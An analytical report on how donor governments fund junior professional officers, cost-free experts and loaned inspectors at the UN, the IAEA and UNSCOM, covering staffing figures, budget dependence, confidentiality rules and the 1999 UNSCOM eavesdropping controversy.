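At the end of 2007, 20 organisations in the UN system had 933 junior professional officers (JPOs). About 30 donors took part, but a few large ones paid for most of the posts. The 12 organisations with significant programmes reported total funding of about $108 million for 899 JPOs, or about $120,000 per JPO. The number of JPOs was equal to about 4 per cent of the system's 21,712 professional staff, but there was roughly one JPO for every three staff in the two lowest professional grades.

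Most JPOs came from the countries that paid for them. The yearly totals for 2003 to 2007 add up to 4,544 JPOs, of whom 306, or 6.7 per cent, came from developing countries. These totals count many people more than once, because most stayed for at least two years. The yearly number from developing countries fell from 75 in 2004 to 51 in 2007, even though the Netherlands had begun offering half of its posts to people from those countries in 2004. Belgium, Italy and Luxembourg also sponsored some JPOs from developing countries, but other donors had stopped, and an association of French-speaking countries had suspended its funding.

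The schemes were still based on a 1961 resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council, which treated JPOs as volunteers in technical assistance for developing countries and barred them from established headquarters posts. But by 2007, 40 per cent of JPOs in the 12 organisations worked at headquarters. The inspectors accepted this change but wanted member states to approve it openly.

The inspectors made nine recommendations. In three, they asked the Council to update the resolution, make the schemes better known and look for ways to fund more candidates from developing countries. They suggested a trust fund that governments, foundations and companies could all pay into. In the other six, they asked the agencies to set priorities for JPO posts, supervise JPOs properly and keep track of their later careers. FAO's Director-General supported the report but said FAO was already doing most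 of what it recommended for agency heads.

### How a temporary scheme changes the permanent staff

Agencies reported that between 30 and 80 per cent of their JPOs stayed on, but some counted only those who won a regular post within a year, while others included short-term contracts. UNDP, whose figures were among the clearest, reported in 2008 that the UN system had taken on 40 per cent of its 620 JPOs from 2000 to 2006 and that former JPOs made up more than 20 per cent of UNDP's professional staff.

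UNDP now estimates that over 57 per cent of people in these junior posts continued in the UN system, averaged over 20 years. The Secretariat's figure is 36.9 per cent over ten years, but it counts only those who moved into staff roles, so the two figures may differ partly because they use different definitions.

A rough calculation shows how a small intake can build up. If JPOs stay for two and a half years on average, about 370 of the 933 finish each year. The United Nations reported a retention rate of 92.2 per cent for Secretariat staff in 2023. If that is an annual rate and also holds for former JPOs across the system, 7.8 per cent of them leave each year. The number of former JPOs on staff grows until as many leave each year as join.

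| Share of JPOs who stay | Join the career staff each year | Former JPOs in the long run | As a share of 21,712 professional staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 110 | 1,400 | 7 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 150 | 1,900 | 9 per cent |
| 57 per cent | 210 | 2,700 | 13 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 300 | 3,800 | 18 per cent |

At the 40 per cent rate, the career staff would eventually include about two former JPOs for every serving one. Getting halfway to that ratio would take eight or nine years. The estimate mixes figures from 2007 and 2023, and nobody seems to know whether former JPOs leave sooner or later than their colleagues. UNDP's actual share was higher than the share in any row of the table, probably because it had more JPOs than any other agency.

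JPOs are well qualified, and some would have joined the UN without a donor's help. Still, if 93 per cent of JPOs are nationals of donor countries, hiring them later brings that imbalance into the permanent staff unless the agency corrects for it. Posta and Terzi found one organisation that would not give JPOs even short-term contracts after their postings, because its staff was already geographically unbalanced.

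Some donors want their JPOs to stay because too few of their nationals work in the agencies. Managers told the inspectors that donors had offered more than once to pay for an extra year if the agency promised the JPO a regular post afterwards. The inspectors called such offers a clear violation of the rules on open competition.

According to Jiji Press' *Number of Japanese Workers at U.N. Agencies Hits Record* (2025), 979 Japanese worked in UN agencies at the end of 2024, close to the government's target of 1,000 but only 2 per cent of the total. The government said it wanted more Japanese in leadership positions and more influence in the UN. Japan funds JPOs, but the figures don't show how many of the 979 started as JPOs.

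### The other way in

In 2008, people usually entered regular junior posts in the Secretariat through the national competitive examination, which the UN has since replaced with the Young Professionals Programme. The exam was open only to candidates from countries with too few nationals on the staff, or none. Like donor-funded recruitment, it therefore selected by nationality, but eligibility depended on a country's shortage of staff in the Secretariat rather than on its ability to pay.

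A young economist from a rich country with too few UN staff could apply for a JPO post and also sit the exam for a permanent post. One from a poor country that already had its share of staff could do neither, unless a donor such as the Netherlands sponsored her as a JPO. A JPO from a donor country with plenty of UN staff could do the job well for two years and still not be allowed to sit the exam.

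Some donors pressed for JPOs to be treated as internal candidates when applying for posts. The inspectors supported career advice for the best JPOs but opposed excusing them from the exam, because that would "jeopardize the integrity of the entry-level recruitment process". UNDP's current rules are a compromise that treats some JPOs as internal candidates but requires a competition for any regular post.

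The JPO route usually took less than a year from an office identifying a need to the JPO starting work, while the exam took far longer. The Joint Inspection Unit's *Review of Staff Recruitment Policies and Practices* (2026) found that ordinary recruitment remains slow across 28 organisations. An office that needs someone soon therefore has good reason to ask a donor, even if it could eventually get a post of its own.

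### What agencies gain, and who chooses the work

In 2008, the main argument for JPOs was their quality. Between 10 and 140 eligible people applied for each post, and a typical JPO spoke two or three languages and had two to four years' work experience. Managers said JPOs made a real difference in small field offices. JPOs mostly valued the experience, though some complained of poor supervision or of work that did not use their skills. Donors also benefit from the training, because a quarter of UNDP's JPOs went on to work in development at home, in ministries, charities, companies or research institutes.

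An agency can come to rely on a JPO who takes over work it has to do anyway. The Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, still had work on gender to complete from an earlier review. In its follow-up notes, UPU (2025) recorded that an Australian JPO had arrived in May 2025 and would be responsible for completing it. The work might not have been done otherwise, but if Australia does not renew the post, the agency will have to find someone else. UNDP tries to prevent such reliance by telling offices not to use JPOs in place of regular posts.

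Donors also strongly influence which work gets extra staff. In 2008, agencies asked for at least three JPOs for every one that donors agreed to fund, and in some agencies the ratio was seven to one or higher. Many agencies passed on their offices' requests without checking them against the agency's priorities. Because the agencies welcomed almost any offer, the inspectors concluded that the choice of posts was "very much donor-driven".

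This influence has limits, since an office has to request a post and describe the job before a donor can fund it. A government that cares about climate change can get more people working on it, but the agency still manages them. Agencies can also do more to steer the choice, as UNICEF and FAO were already doing in 2008. UNDP now ranks requests by its strategic plan and gives priority to crisis countries and short-staffed offices. The donor still makes the final choice, usually in its capital and often after consulting its embassies.

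In *United Nations Junior Professional Officer (JPO) in Recruitment and Selection*, the International Labour Organization (ILO) recently advertised for someone to help develop its personnel strategy for 2026–2029. A main aim of the post's department is to attract staff from under-represented countries. A JPO could do this well and would answer to supervisors, but a donor government has an obvious interest in the result.

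The strongest objection is still that most people cannot apply. Donors can sponsor candidates from other countries, but Italy, which does, reserved only two of its 47 posts for candidates from developing countries in 2026, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry. Agencies can also pay for junior posts themselves. FAO had placed 150 people since 1995 through a regular-budget scheme for countries with too few staff at the agency or none, which does little to offset an intake of several hundred JPOs a year.

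Published statistics can hide the imbalance. The World Food Programme reported that 65 per cent of its staff at P-2, the usual grade for JPOs, came from developing countries at the end of 2024. But the headline figures on gender and region in the same report, WFP (2025), exclude JPOs. Although it is reasonable to leave temporary staff out of a report on career staff, readers cannot see how the agency's offices would look with JPOs included.

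### JPO numbers and the budget cuts

The Secretariat's programme had 380 JPOs and special assistants to resident coordinators in February 2024. Its departments reported 169 JPOs in 2007, though that count may not have covered all the same posts. UNDP's JPO Service Centre had 198 JPOs and specialists at a slightly more senior level in August 2025, down from about 270 in 2008. This drop does not necessarily mean that UNDP itself has fewer, because the centre also handles JPOs for other agencies and its clients have changed.

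The 380 people in these posts at the Secretariat were of 37 nationalities, but only 28 governments sponsored them, so people of at least nine nationalities must have been sponsored by a government other than their own. The UN's sponsorship agreements are no longer only with rich countries. The 41 countries that have one include China, Egypt, Mongolia and South Africa, but 13 of the 41 were not sponsoring anyone at the time.

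Because donors pay for JPO posts, cuts to the UN's regular budget in 2025 and 2026 did not close them directly. The UN staff college's orientation course, which many new JPOs attend, had 140 participants in 2022, 61 in 2023 and 110 in 2025, according to the college's *Our Journey*. Italy offered 56 posts in 2025, according to Impactpool's *Italy Opens 56 Junior Professional Officer (JPO) Positions with the UN*, and 47 in 2026. But Italy's programme depends on what its government can spend each year, so the drop may be unrelated to the UN cuts.

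The cuts are more likely to affect JPOs when their postings end. The shortage of junior posts was already the main obstacle to hiring them in 2008, and a UN that is cutting staff will have fewer to offer. A fall in hiring would show up slowly in UNDP's retention figure, which is an average over 20 years. Agencies that are short of money also have more reason to ask donors for JPOs, so the schemes could grow while fewer of their JPOs find permanent jobs.

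### JPOs in an oversight body

The Joint Inspection Unit also takes JPOs. They made up two of the 23 staff in its secretariat, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025). The unit's anniversary article, *Developing the Next Generation of Oversight Professionals*, lists eight governments that have sponsored JPOs since 2014: Austria, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Russia and the United States.

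These JPOs join review teams for one or two years, help gather the evidence behind recommendations and deal directly with senior managers across the UN system. On independence, the article states only in general terms that investing in young professionals helps the unit's "expertise, values and independence" to "evolve across generations". It describes no safeguards specific to JPOs, although they must follow the same staff rules as their colleagues.

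Some of the unit's reviews cover topics in which the sponsoring governments have an interest. In 2025 it published a review of how donors assess UN organisations, and it was considering another for 2026 on the role of earmarked money. A JPO working on such a review could be helping to judge the practices of the government that pays for the post. Nothing suggests that a JPO influenced either review on a government's behalf, and the inspectors are responsible for the conclusions. The unit has only two JPOs, so it could easily assign them to other reviews.

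## What does the International Atomic Energy Agency use cost-free experts and donor-funded posts for?

The IAEA takes JPOs too, and governments paid for 57 of them between June 2023 and June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). The agency also borrows cost-free experts, who have far more experience. Some of them work in the Department of Safeguards, which checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors visit nuclear plants, install cameras and compare each state's records of its uranium and plutonium with what they find. States under inspection therefore reveal a great deal to an agency whose members include their rivals, and they have reason to care who pays the people handling the information.

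The agency mostly turns to donors for work that its members want but have not included in the regular budget, and for specialists it lacks. The first need has grown for decades.

### More to inspect, little more money

In *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in 2016, Trevor Findlay concluded that the IAEA had too little money for its core functions and that its increasing reliance on voluntary funding was a problem. He wrote that in most of the previous 15 years, members had let the regular budget rise only with inflation, a policy called zero real growth. Meanwhile, the agency had much more to inspect. The US National Nuclear Security Administration estimated that over 25 years the number of facilities under safeguards had more than tripled and the amount of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials closest to use in a bomb, had grown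 sixfold.

The agency had about 250 inspectors, the same number as for several years. It may still have done more checking, because remote cameras took over some of the work and the number of analysts increased. The agency planned to replace 200 to 250 old cameras in 2016–2017 for about €7 million, but the budget covered none of it.

*Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, attributes the limits on the IAEA's budget to the Geneva Group, in which the main Western contributors coordinate their positions. In the 1980s the group began to press for zero real growth in budgets across the UN system, whatever each agency's role. It later moved to zero nominal growth, under which budgets do not rise with inflation.

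A government that resists increases in the IAEA's regular budget can also be a generous donor. In 2013 the United States, which faced automatic cuts to its own federal budget, did not accept a modest increase for inflation until July. Yet in 2004 it had provided $45.3 million for safeguards in dues and voluntary cash, over 34 per cent of the safeguards budget, and US agencies had added technical support worth an estimated $27.2 million. Voluntary contributions let the donor, rather than the members together, decide what the money is for.

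Verification also competes with the agency's other work. In the 2016–2017 budget, safeguards was the only major programme not listed among the priorities, although the Director General's introduction mentioned "the growing need for verification". Many developing countries joined the IAEA for help with medicine, farming and energy. In May 2026 the Group of 77 (2026) told the agency's budget committee that safety, safeguards and the promotion of peaceful uses were equally important, and that the agency should give more attention to promotion. A government that wants more inspections must therefore persuade members with other priorities to pay for them, or pay for them itself.

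Inspections that depend on donations can come close to losing their funding, as happened in Iran in 2015. The agency spent €12.47 million on verification there in 2014, up from €3.1 million in 2009. Some of the new work came from the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013, which several of the world's most powerful governments had negotiated with Iran. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, sought another €4.6 million from donors for this work. On 25 August 2015 he told the Board of Governors that the agency needed €800,000 a month for it and that the donations would run out at the end of September, about five weeks later.

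The agency had expected large savings from integrated safeguards, under which it inspects a state less intensively once it has drawn broad conclusions about the state's compliance. But in 2011 its external auditor found that the secretariat could not quantify those savings, and urged it to set up a better system of control. Two studies that the US Department of Energy had sponsored a year earlier also cast doubt on the savings. One concluded that higher costs would probably exceed the savings from doing less fieldwork. The other projected costs up to 2030 and found that the agency's safeguards duties would "quickly outstrip its resources" without a much larger regular budget. US national laboratories carried out both studies, so this evidence comes from the agency's largest backer, but it suggests that US experts did not think gifts alone could close the funding gap.

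Findlay has since told Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, that inspectors will also need new methods for small modular reactors and other new designs. He thought a huge budget increase was unlikely.

### What the accounts show

The IAEA received €724.1 million in 2024, according to *The Agency’s Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025). Members' dues provided €423.3 million (58 per cent) and voluntary contributions €258.6 million. Most of the rest was interest. The Group of 77's figures for 2025 show a further fall in voluntary contributions.

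| Year | Total revenue | Voluntary contributions | Voluntary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €738.2 million | €292.9 million | 39.7 per cent |
| 2024 | €724.1 million | €258.6 million | 35.7 per cent |
| 2025 | €708.2 million | about €246 million | 34.7 per cent |

By this measure the agency has become less reliant on gifts since 2023, mainly because donors gave less. But the figures combine two kinds of gift. The first goes to the Technical Cooperation Fund, which has an agreed target each year and pays for projects in members that need help. The second is extrabudgetary money, which donors offer for particular activities. Most of it goes into the Extrabudgetary Programme Fund, which received €147.1 million in revenue in 2024, a fifth of the agency's total revenue.

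Staff costs rose by 14.6 per cent in 2024, from €346.5 million to €397.0 million, and the agency lists more extrabudgetary posts as one of the causes. Pay increases and a larger allowance for untaken leave also contributed, and the agency does not say in its explanation how much the new posts added. A change to retired employees' health insurance had reduced the 2023 figure by €20.5 million. Without that one-time saving, staff costs would have risen by about 8 per cent.

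The extra posts came in a year when donors' contributions to the Extrabudgetary Programme Fund fell by €37.3 million and spending from it rose by €24.4 million. The fund still ended the year with a surplus of €5.9 million, but after another year of similar changes the agency would have had to cut activities or use its reserves.

Much of the fall came from changes in what donors wanted to support. They gave €23.2 million less than in 2023 for assistance to Ukraine, where IAEA staff are stationed at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and €10.6 million less for a cancer care programme. They gave €6.9 million more for a food programme. Regular spending on verification rose only slightly, from €161.8 million to €164.4 million.

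The agency's budgets also list work that it would do if donors paid. For 2025 the IAEA planned operations worth €435.8 million from the regular budget and another €160.8 million that it called "unfunded", so the regular budget had no money for more than a quarter of the planned work. In 2016 the agency had expected only €50 million in extrabudgetary money outside technical cooperation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a forecast of gifts and the later one includes work that donors may never fund. Still, the Group of 77 noted in 2026 that the unfunded part of the budget was growing again.

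Late dues have made the problem worse. At the end of 2024 members owed €48.8 million to the regular budget, or 11.5 per cent of that year's dues. A year later they owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the dues for 2025, which the EU (2026) called "unprecedented". In June 2026 the EU (2026) told the Board it was deeply concerned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and that more than half the members had not yet paid. According to The Korea Times, the United States and China, which together owe 45 per cent of the dues, had increasingly failed to pay on time.

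In June 2025, 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier, when the total number of posts was almost the same. Over those two years, 249 regular professional staff left and 175 joined. The Director General said budget constraints had delayed recruitment. He has also capped staff costs at 75 per cent of the operational regular budget, and in May 2026 they stood at 74 per cent. With a budget the size of the one for 2025, staff costs could rise by about €4 million before reaching the cap.

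A donor-funded post needs no dues and does not count towards a cap on regular-budget spending. For the most secure kind of cost-free expert, the donor must deposit the money before the agency makes a job offer. An office with a vacancy it cannot fill may therefore find it easier to hire a cost-free expert than a regular employee. The agency's criteria allow an office to use a cost-free expert solely because regular funds are lacking.

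### Three contracts

The IAEA explained the terms to governments in an August 2019 leaflet. The donor and the agency negotiate which type of contract to use.

| | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Staff appointment by the Director General | Special service agreement | Special service agreement |
| Donor | A member state | A state or an institution | A state or institution from a developing country with a non-convertible currency |
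| Money | The donor gives the IAEA the full cost, and the IAEA pays the expert | The donor pays the expert directly | The donor and the IAEA share the cost |
| Work | A graded specialist job | Specific tasks | Specific tasks |
| Length | One to two years at first, seven at most | Up to two years at first, three at most | Up to two years at first, three at most |
| Confidential safeguards information | Yes, if the job requires it | No | No |

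Type A experts can hold senior jobs, with grades from P-3, which requires five years of relevant experience, to P-5, which requires ten and is the highest grade below director. Type B and type C experts have no grade. They follow a task list and must be under 70 unless they work entirely from home. Someone on these contracts could therefore do the whole job without moving to Vienna, perhaps in the same building as the employer who pays their salary. The agency could still judge the finished work, but it would know less about who else had influenced it.

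The IAEA usually starts the process by writing to governments that might pay for an expert in a given field. Sometimes a government first tells a senior official that it would like to fund someone for a particular programme. The agency then reviews whether it needs such a person and, if it does, sends the government a formal request. Because the file contains an IAEA request in both cases, only the earlier correspondence would show how often the idea came from donors.

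For a type A post, the government advertises the job or looks for candidates in its own way and proposes at least three. The agency interviews those who are eligible and tells the government the outcome. Under the leaflet's procedure, the agency has a real choice, but only among people the government has already approved. The agency's public website describes this simply as selection by donor countries. A type B or C donor can offer a single expert, with a written commitment to cover the relevant costs, in which case the agency can reject that person but has nobody to compare them with.

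### The rules on rank and secrets

Type A experts may not manage, supervise, represent the agency, make policy or take decisions. This prevents a donor's nominee from running a section or speaking for the agency in talks with a government. The Group of 77 had complained about nominees doing such work at the UN in 1997. The leaflet does not repeat the ban for types B and C, perhaps because those experts only carry out agreed tasks.

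Under the second rule, an expert in the Department of Safeguards who needs material classified as Safeguards Confidential must have a type A contract. According to the leaflet, the rule is based on the agency's standard agreements with inspected states, which limit what the agency may disclose about their facilities. Type A experts work under the Director General's authority, so he has more control over them than over someone on a service agreement.

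The guidelines proposed for the UN in 1997 would have kept loaned staff off all confidential work, but the IAEA lets some experts handle confidential information if they join the staff. This makes sense for a technical agency, because an enrichment specialist could do little to help inspectors without seeing data from enrichment plants.

However, the confidentiality rule depends on the type of contract. A staff contract gives the expert a clear duty of confidentiality and lets the agency discipline the expert during the contract. The expert still has ties to the donor, who must agree to any extension. The agency also has no control over the expert's next job, which may be with the donor.

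The rule on types of contract also covers only one class of information in one department. The agency's nuclear security staff advise states on protecting nuclear material from theft, and details of a plant's weak points could be as sensitive as inspection data. The rule does not protect those details, though other rules may.

### Supplying people through Brookhaven

Many donors support the agency's safeguards through Member State Support Programmes, in which governments give the Department of Safeguards equipment, research and training as well as people. The United States runs its programme through Brookhaven National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory in New York State, which shares the agency's job descriptions with potential American candidates.

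Under this arrangement, a laboratory with contacts in the field can find, say, a software security specialist, so the agency does not have to search a country of more than 300 million people itself. Candidates can learn about a job from people who understand the work. The US government also benefits, because it learns early which skills the department lacks and can decide which gaps to fill.

That knowledge does not give the United States any authority over the department's work. But a government with a permanent office for recruiting experts can more easily propose three good candidates than a government that starts from nothing each time. Even if the agency judged every application fairly, its cost-free experts would tend to come from countries with large nuclear industries and well-organised programmes.

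### A job that controls access

The IAEA's undated *Job Description Cost-Free Expert Identity and Access Management Specialist*, posted on Brookhaven's site, describes a job in the office that runs the safeguards department's computer systems. The document does not give the type of contract, but the P-4 grade and the required seven years' experience match the terms for type A.

An identity and access system checks that people logging in are who they claim to be, then determines what they may open. For example, an inspector may be allowed to read the files on one country but not those on its neighbour. The authorisation part of the system stores that permission and applies it each time the inspector requests a file. If the permission is wrong, the inspector may see secrets he does not need to know, or may be unable to do his job.

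The specialist "manages the evaluation, implementation and maintenance of authorization systems" for the whole department. The specialist also advises on security weaknesses, assesses new designs and develops criteria for deciding where the department most needs protection. The specialist reports to a team leader, under the general supervision of a section head, and supervises no staff.

Most of these duties fit the rule on rank, because managing a computer system is different from managing people, and the specialist recommends measures that others can accept or reject. The ban on making policy is harder to reconcile with the job, because the duties include developing new security policies. The agency could reasonably answer that a specialist drafts technical rules and a manager approves them. But a manager who requested an expert because nobody in the section has the necessary skills may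 not be able to spot a bad draft.

The specialist's access is separate from rank. Someone who maintains an authorisation system may be able to change permissions, create accounts or read the logs that record who opened which file. The job description does not state whether this specialist could do any of this on the live system. Even without such powers, the specialist would learn how the department protects its secrets and where the protection is weak. A division director has far more authority but may have no technical means of opening files outside his or her own area. The rule on rank would bar a cost-free expert from the director's job but allow one to maintain the system that controls the director's access.

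The confidentiality rule addresses the problem more directly, because it puts a specialist who needs secret files on a staff contract. But it only determines who may have access, not how much. To limit access, an agency needs technical controls, such as requiring a second person to approve changes to permissions and storing the logs where the specialist cannot alter them. A regular employee in the same job would need the same controls, since anyone can make a mistake or take a bribe, but a loaned specialist could also face pressure from the lender.

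The IAEA may well use such controls, which a job description would not normally list, and the description contains no sign that anyone misused the post. The job was meant to make safeguards information harder to steal. Leaving the post empty because only a donor would pay for it might have kept out one government's nominee but left the agency's systems open to many others.

### How many experts, and from where?

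The contract terms of the IAEA's cost-free experts are easier to find than the number of experts. The agency's staffing report, issued every two years, defines regular staff as people paid from the regular budget on fixed-term contracts of at least a year. This excludes type A experts and holders of extrabudgetary posts, although both are employees. The report gives the numbers of JPOs, interns and consultants, but for cost-free experts it mentions only general information on a portal for member states.

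| People working for the IAEA | Latest figure in the staffing report |
|---|---|
| Regular professional staff | 1,136 on 1 June 2025 |
| Consultants paid from the regular budget | 280 on 1 June 2025 |
| JPOs | 57 over two years |
| Interns | 311 over two years |
| Holders of extrabudgetary posts | Not counted |
| Cost-free experts | Not counted |

The accounts allow a very rough estimate of the staff costs that the regular budget does not cover. If staff took up 74 per cent of the operational regular budget in 2024, as in 2026, they cost that budget a little over €310 million. Total staff costs in 2024 were €397.0 million, which would leave €80 million or so, about a fifth of the total, outside the regular budget. The true share is probably lower, because the accounts include future health and other benefits that the budget treats differently. Type B experts would not appear in either figure,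 since their donors pay them directly.

The agency calculates whether a region is under-represented by comparing its regular staff with its share of the regular budget. By this measure, North America was short of 31 people in June 2025 and the Far East was short of 52. A country in either region could be supplying many cost-free experts and junior professional officers without reducing the shortfall, because the calculation covers only regular staff. Governments that see too few of their nationals on the regular staff may even offer more experts to compensate.

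A varied group of sixteen countries has agreements to send JPOs to the IAEA, including China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and several European countries. The staffing report does not break the 57 down by sponsor, so it is unclear whether a few countries supply most of them. Developing countries provided 34.9 per cent of regular professional staff, but that figure does not cover donor-funded staff.

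Findlay found a similar gap in the agency's budget documents, which left out cost-free experts and other help in kind, although the agency had included help in kind many years earlier. Members who looked only at the budget would have underestimated the cost of the agency's work. They can now see from the IAEA's list of unfunded work what the regular budget leaves out, which is a step towards the full budgets that ACABQ wanted at the UN in 1997. A count of experts by department and lender would also show them which departments depend on which lenders.

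### Help with conditions

In May 2026 the Group of 77 thanked donors for their contributions to the IAEA but warned that "over reliance" on extrabudgetary money could harm the agency's effectiveness and independence and make its activities harder to sustain. The Group's statement included no example of a donor or cost-free expert changing a finding.

The Group also supported the Director General's plan to find new kinds of donor. The two positions are compatible because an agency is more vulnerable when a single donor funds a vital activity, even if the sum is small, than when many donors together provide a third of its income. The Group also worried that the search for donors might take money from technical cooperation, which matters most to its members.

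The agency's rules reasonably address the concern about individual experts. A department must need the work, the agency interviews the candidates, and type A experts may not accept instructions from any government. Donors can point out that they are paying for work that all members have approved in principle but have not funded. The agency also has over a thousand regular professionals, whereas the experts at the UN's Iraq weapons commission were mostly on loan. But none of this protects a programme from losing its donors. The external auditor gave the 2024 and 2025 accounts a clean opinion, which means the figures were fairly stated but doesn't rule out heavy dependence on one government.

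Iran has long accused the IAEA of political bias. Its complaints concern the agency's reports and leadership, and a biased report would not in itself prove that loaned staff were to blame. Proving that would require evidence that an expert had passed information to a lender or altered an assessment on its behalf. An inspected state is unlikely to have such evidence because it cannot see who handles its files inside the agency. It may reasonably want to know how many of those people a rival government is paying.

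Experts also take knowledge with them when they leave. A type B or C expert must leave within three years. A type A expert can stay for up to seven if the donor keeps agreeing, but any earlier service with the agency counts towards the limit. A specialist who spent several years building an access system would know why the department made each choice, but a successor might have only the documents. The agency can reduce the loss by having the specialist and successor overlap for a few months, if a donor will pay for both.

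Regular staff leave as well, so not all of this loss comes from borrowing people. Of the agency's 1,136 regular professionals in June 2025, 277 will reach retirement age within seven years and another 83 were on their final contracts. Together they make up nearly a third of the total. Thirty of those due to reach retirement age by 2027 work in the Department of Safeguards. Cost-free experts can fill some of the gaps for a while, but they will have no new regular staff to train if the agency cannot afford to recruit them in the meantime.

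## What happened when arms inspectors and ceasefire monitors were on loan?

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear work and could draw on its own specialists in enrichment and reprocessing. The Council gave the rest to a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which started with no staff. At UNSCOM's request, governments provided and paid its professional staff, while the UN paid the support staff.

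UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its equipment as well as its inspectors. Germany provided helicopters, France protective suits and gas masks, Britain computers and the United States laboratory equipment.

### Why the commission wanted people from intelligence

The Council had expected Iraq to declare its weapons so that inspectors could check the list and supervise their destruction. Iraq hid many of them instead, and concealed the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995. UNSCOM therefore needed people who could work out where Iraq might have hidden a missile component, as well as engineers who could identify it.

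Scott Ritter, later UNSCOM's best-known inspector, was one of these. In *Scott Ritter* (Sutterlin 1998), an interview for Yale's oral history project, he said he joined in September 1991, just after leaving active service as a US Marine Corps intelligence officer. Charles Duelfer, deputy to the commission's executive chairman, said in Sutterlin's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* that he came on secondment from the US State Department.

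UNSCOM could not gather secret intelligence itself. According to the Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, UNSCOM accepted information from any UN member, including Israel, and its experts evaluated each tip before deciding what to do. Iraq changed its concealment methods every 30 days, so a tip could soon be out of date.

By 1999 the loaned inspectors had destroyed or accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles, and had overseen or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions and 600 tonnes of chemical agents. These figures come from Amorim (1999), *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, the report of a review panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim. People from UNSCOM and the IAEA held 14 of the panel's 20 seats, so it was partly judging its own members' work, but it also listed what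 the inspectors had failed to resolve.

Information also went from UNSCOM to governments. During an early inspection in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings directly to Washington. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, said he had objected strongly and stopped the practice. But he could not stop inspectors from talking once they got home. In January 1999 a senior US official said that Americans worked only for UNSCOM while on its teams, and that the government debriefed them afterwards. In the 1997 debate, the US delegate had counted such knowledge as a benefit of staff loans.

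### Two eavesdropping operations

The spying controversy involved two operations in Iraq, which differed in who knew about them and in how good the evidence is.

| | Radio scanners | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| What the equipment picked up | Coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security forces | Microwave links between army commanders and their units |
| Who handled it in Iraq | UNSCOM inspectors, then automatic US devices from 1998 | Technicians lent by the United States |
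| Who knew at UNSCOM | The chairman, who approved it | Neither chairman, according to press sources |
| Value to UNSCOM | Delayed evidence of how Iraq hid weapons | None |
| Evidence | US officials confirmed it in January 1999 | Anonymous officials and classified documents; the US government would neither confirm nor deny it |

Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*, a Washington Post article based on accounts from US and UN officials, that Ritter came up with the idea of using scanners and asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved the missions in 1996. The inspectors recorded, among other things, warnings to weapons sites that an inspection team was coming. They could not act on these warnings at the time because they first had to send the recordings to Britain, Israel or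 the United States for decoding and translation, but the recordings did help them understand how Iraq moved and hid its weapons.

The Iraqi forces that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both. Anyone listening for information about one would also learn about the other. Ekeus said he had told members of the Security Council about this in early 1997.

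In March 1998 the United States took over the operation. It installed automatic monitors that sent the messages by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the results, Duelfer and Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the NSA returned partial ones. US officials maintained that they passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but UNSCOM could not check this. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit NSA headquarters and inspect the raw material.

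A more serious case involved the video cameras that UNSCOM had installed at Iraqi factories and research sites from 1993. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary military communications. At least two other technicians whom the United States lent to run the cameras worked for the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) clandestine service.

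American officials told him they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control and decided they were unlikely to be found out. They already had the scanner operation but wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body.

The engineer in charge told UNSCOM so little about his work that he clashed repeatedly with its director of operations, James Moore, a US Air Force colonel. Washington, which had lent both men and could remove either, eventually recalled Moore. Gellman does not say that the clashes were the reason.

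### What officials confirmed and what inspectors alleged

On 6 January 1999, Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American eavesdropping, according to Annan's confidants. Lynch (1999) published similar claims in The Boston Globe the same day, in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*. Annan's spokesman rejected this account of Annan's beliefs in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). Butler denied the reports in New York that evening, saying "Are we spies? Absolutely not!", according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

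The US government's position changed within days. Officials first declined to comment. They then acknowledged receiving intelligence as a by-product of inspections but denied a joint effort to overthrow Saddam Hussein (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). By 8 January they had confirmed the scanner operation and admitted that Washington kept whatever it judged irrelevant to UNSCOM. They argued that this was within UNSCOM's mandate.

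Officials were less consistent about the people on the teams. Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness* quotes a New York Times report of 7 January that US officials had admitted American spies worked undercover as inspectors. On the same day, the senior official who described the debriefings denied that the United States had put people on UN teams as its agents. Both statements could be true if the spies' superiors had told them to work only for UNSCOM during an inspection, but nobody outside the US government could verify that.

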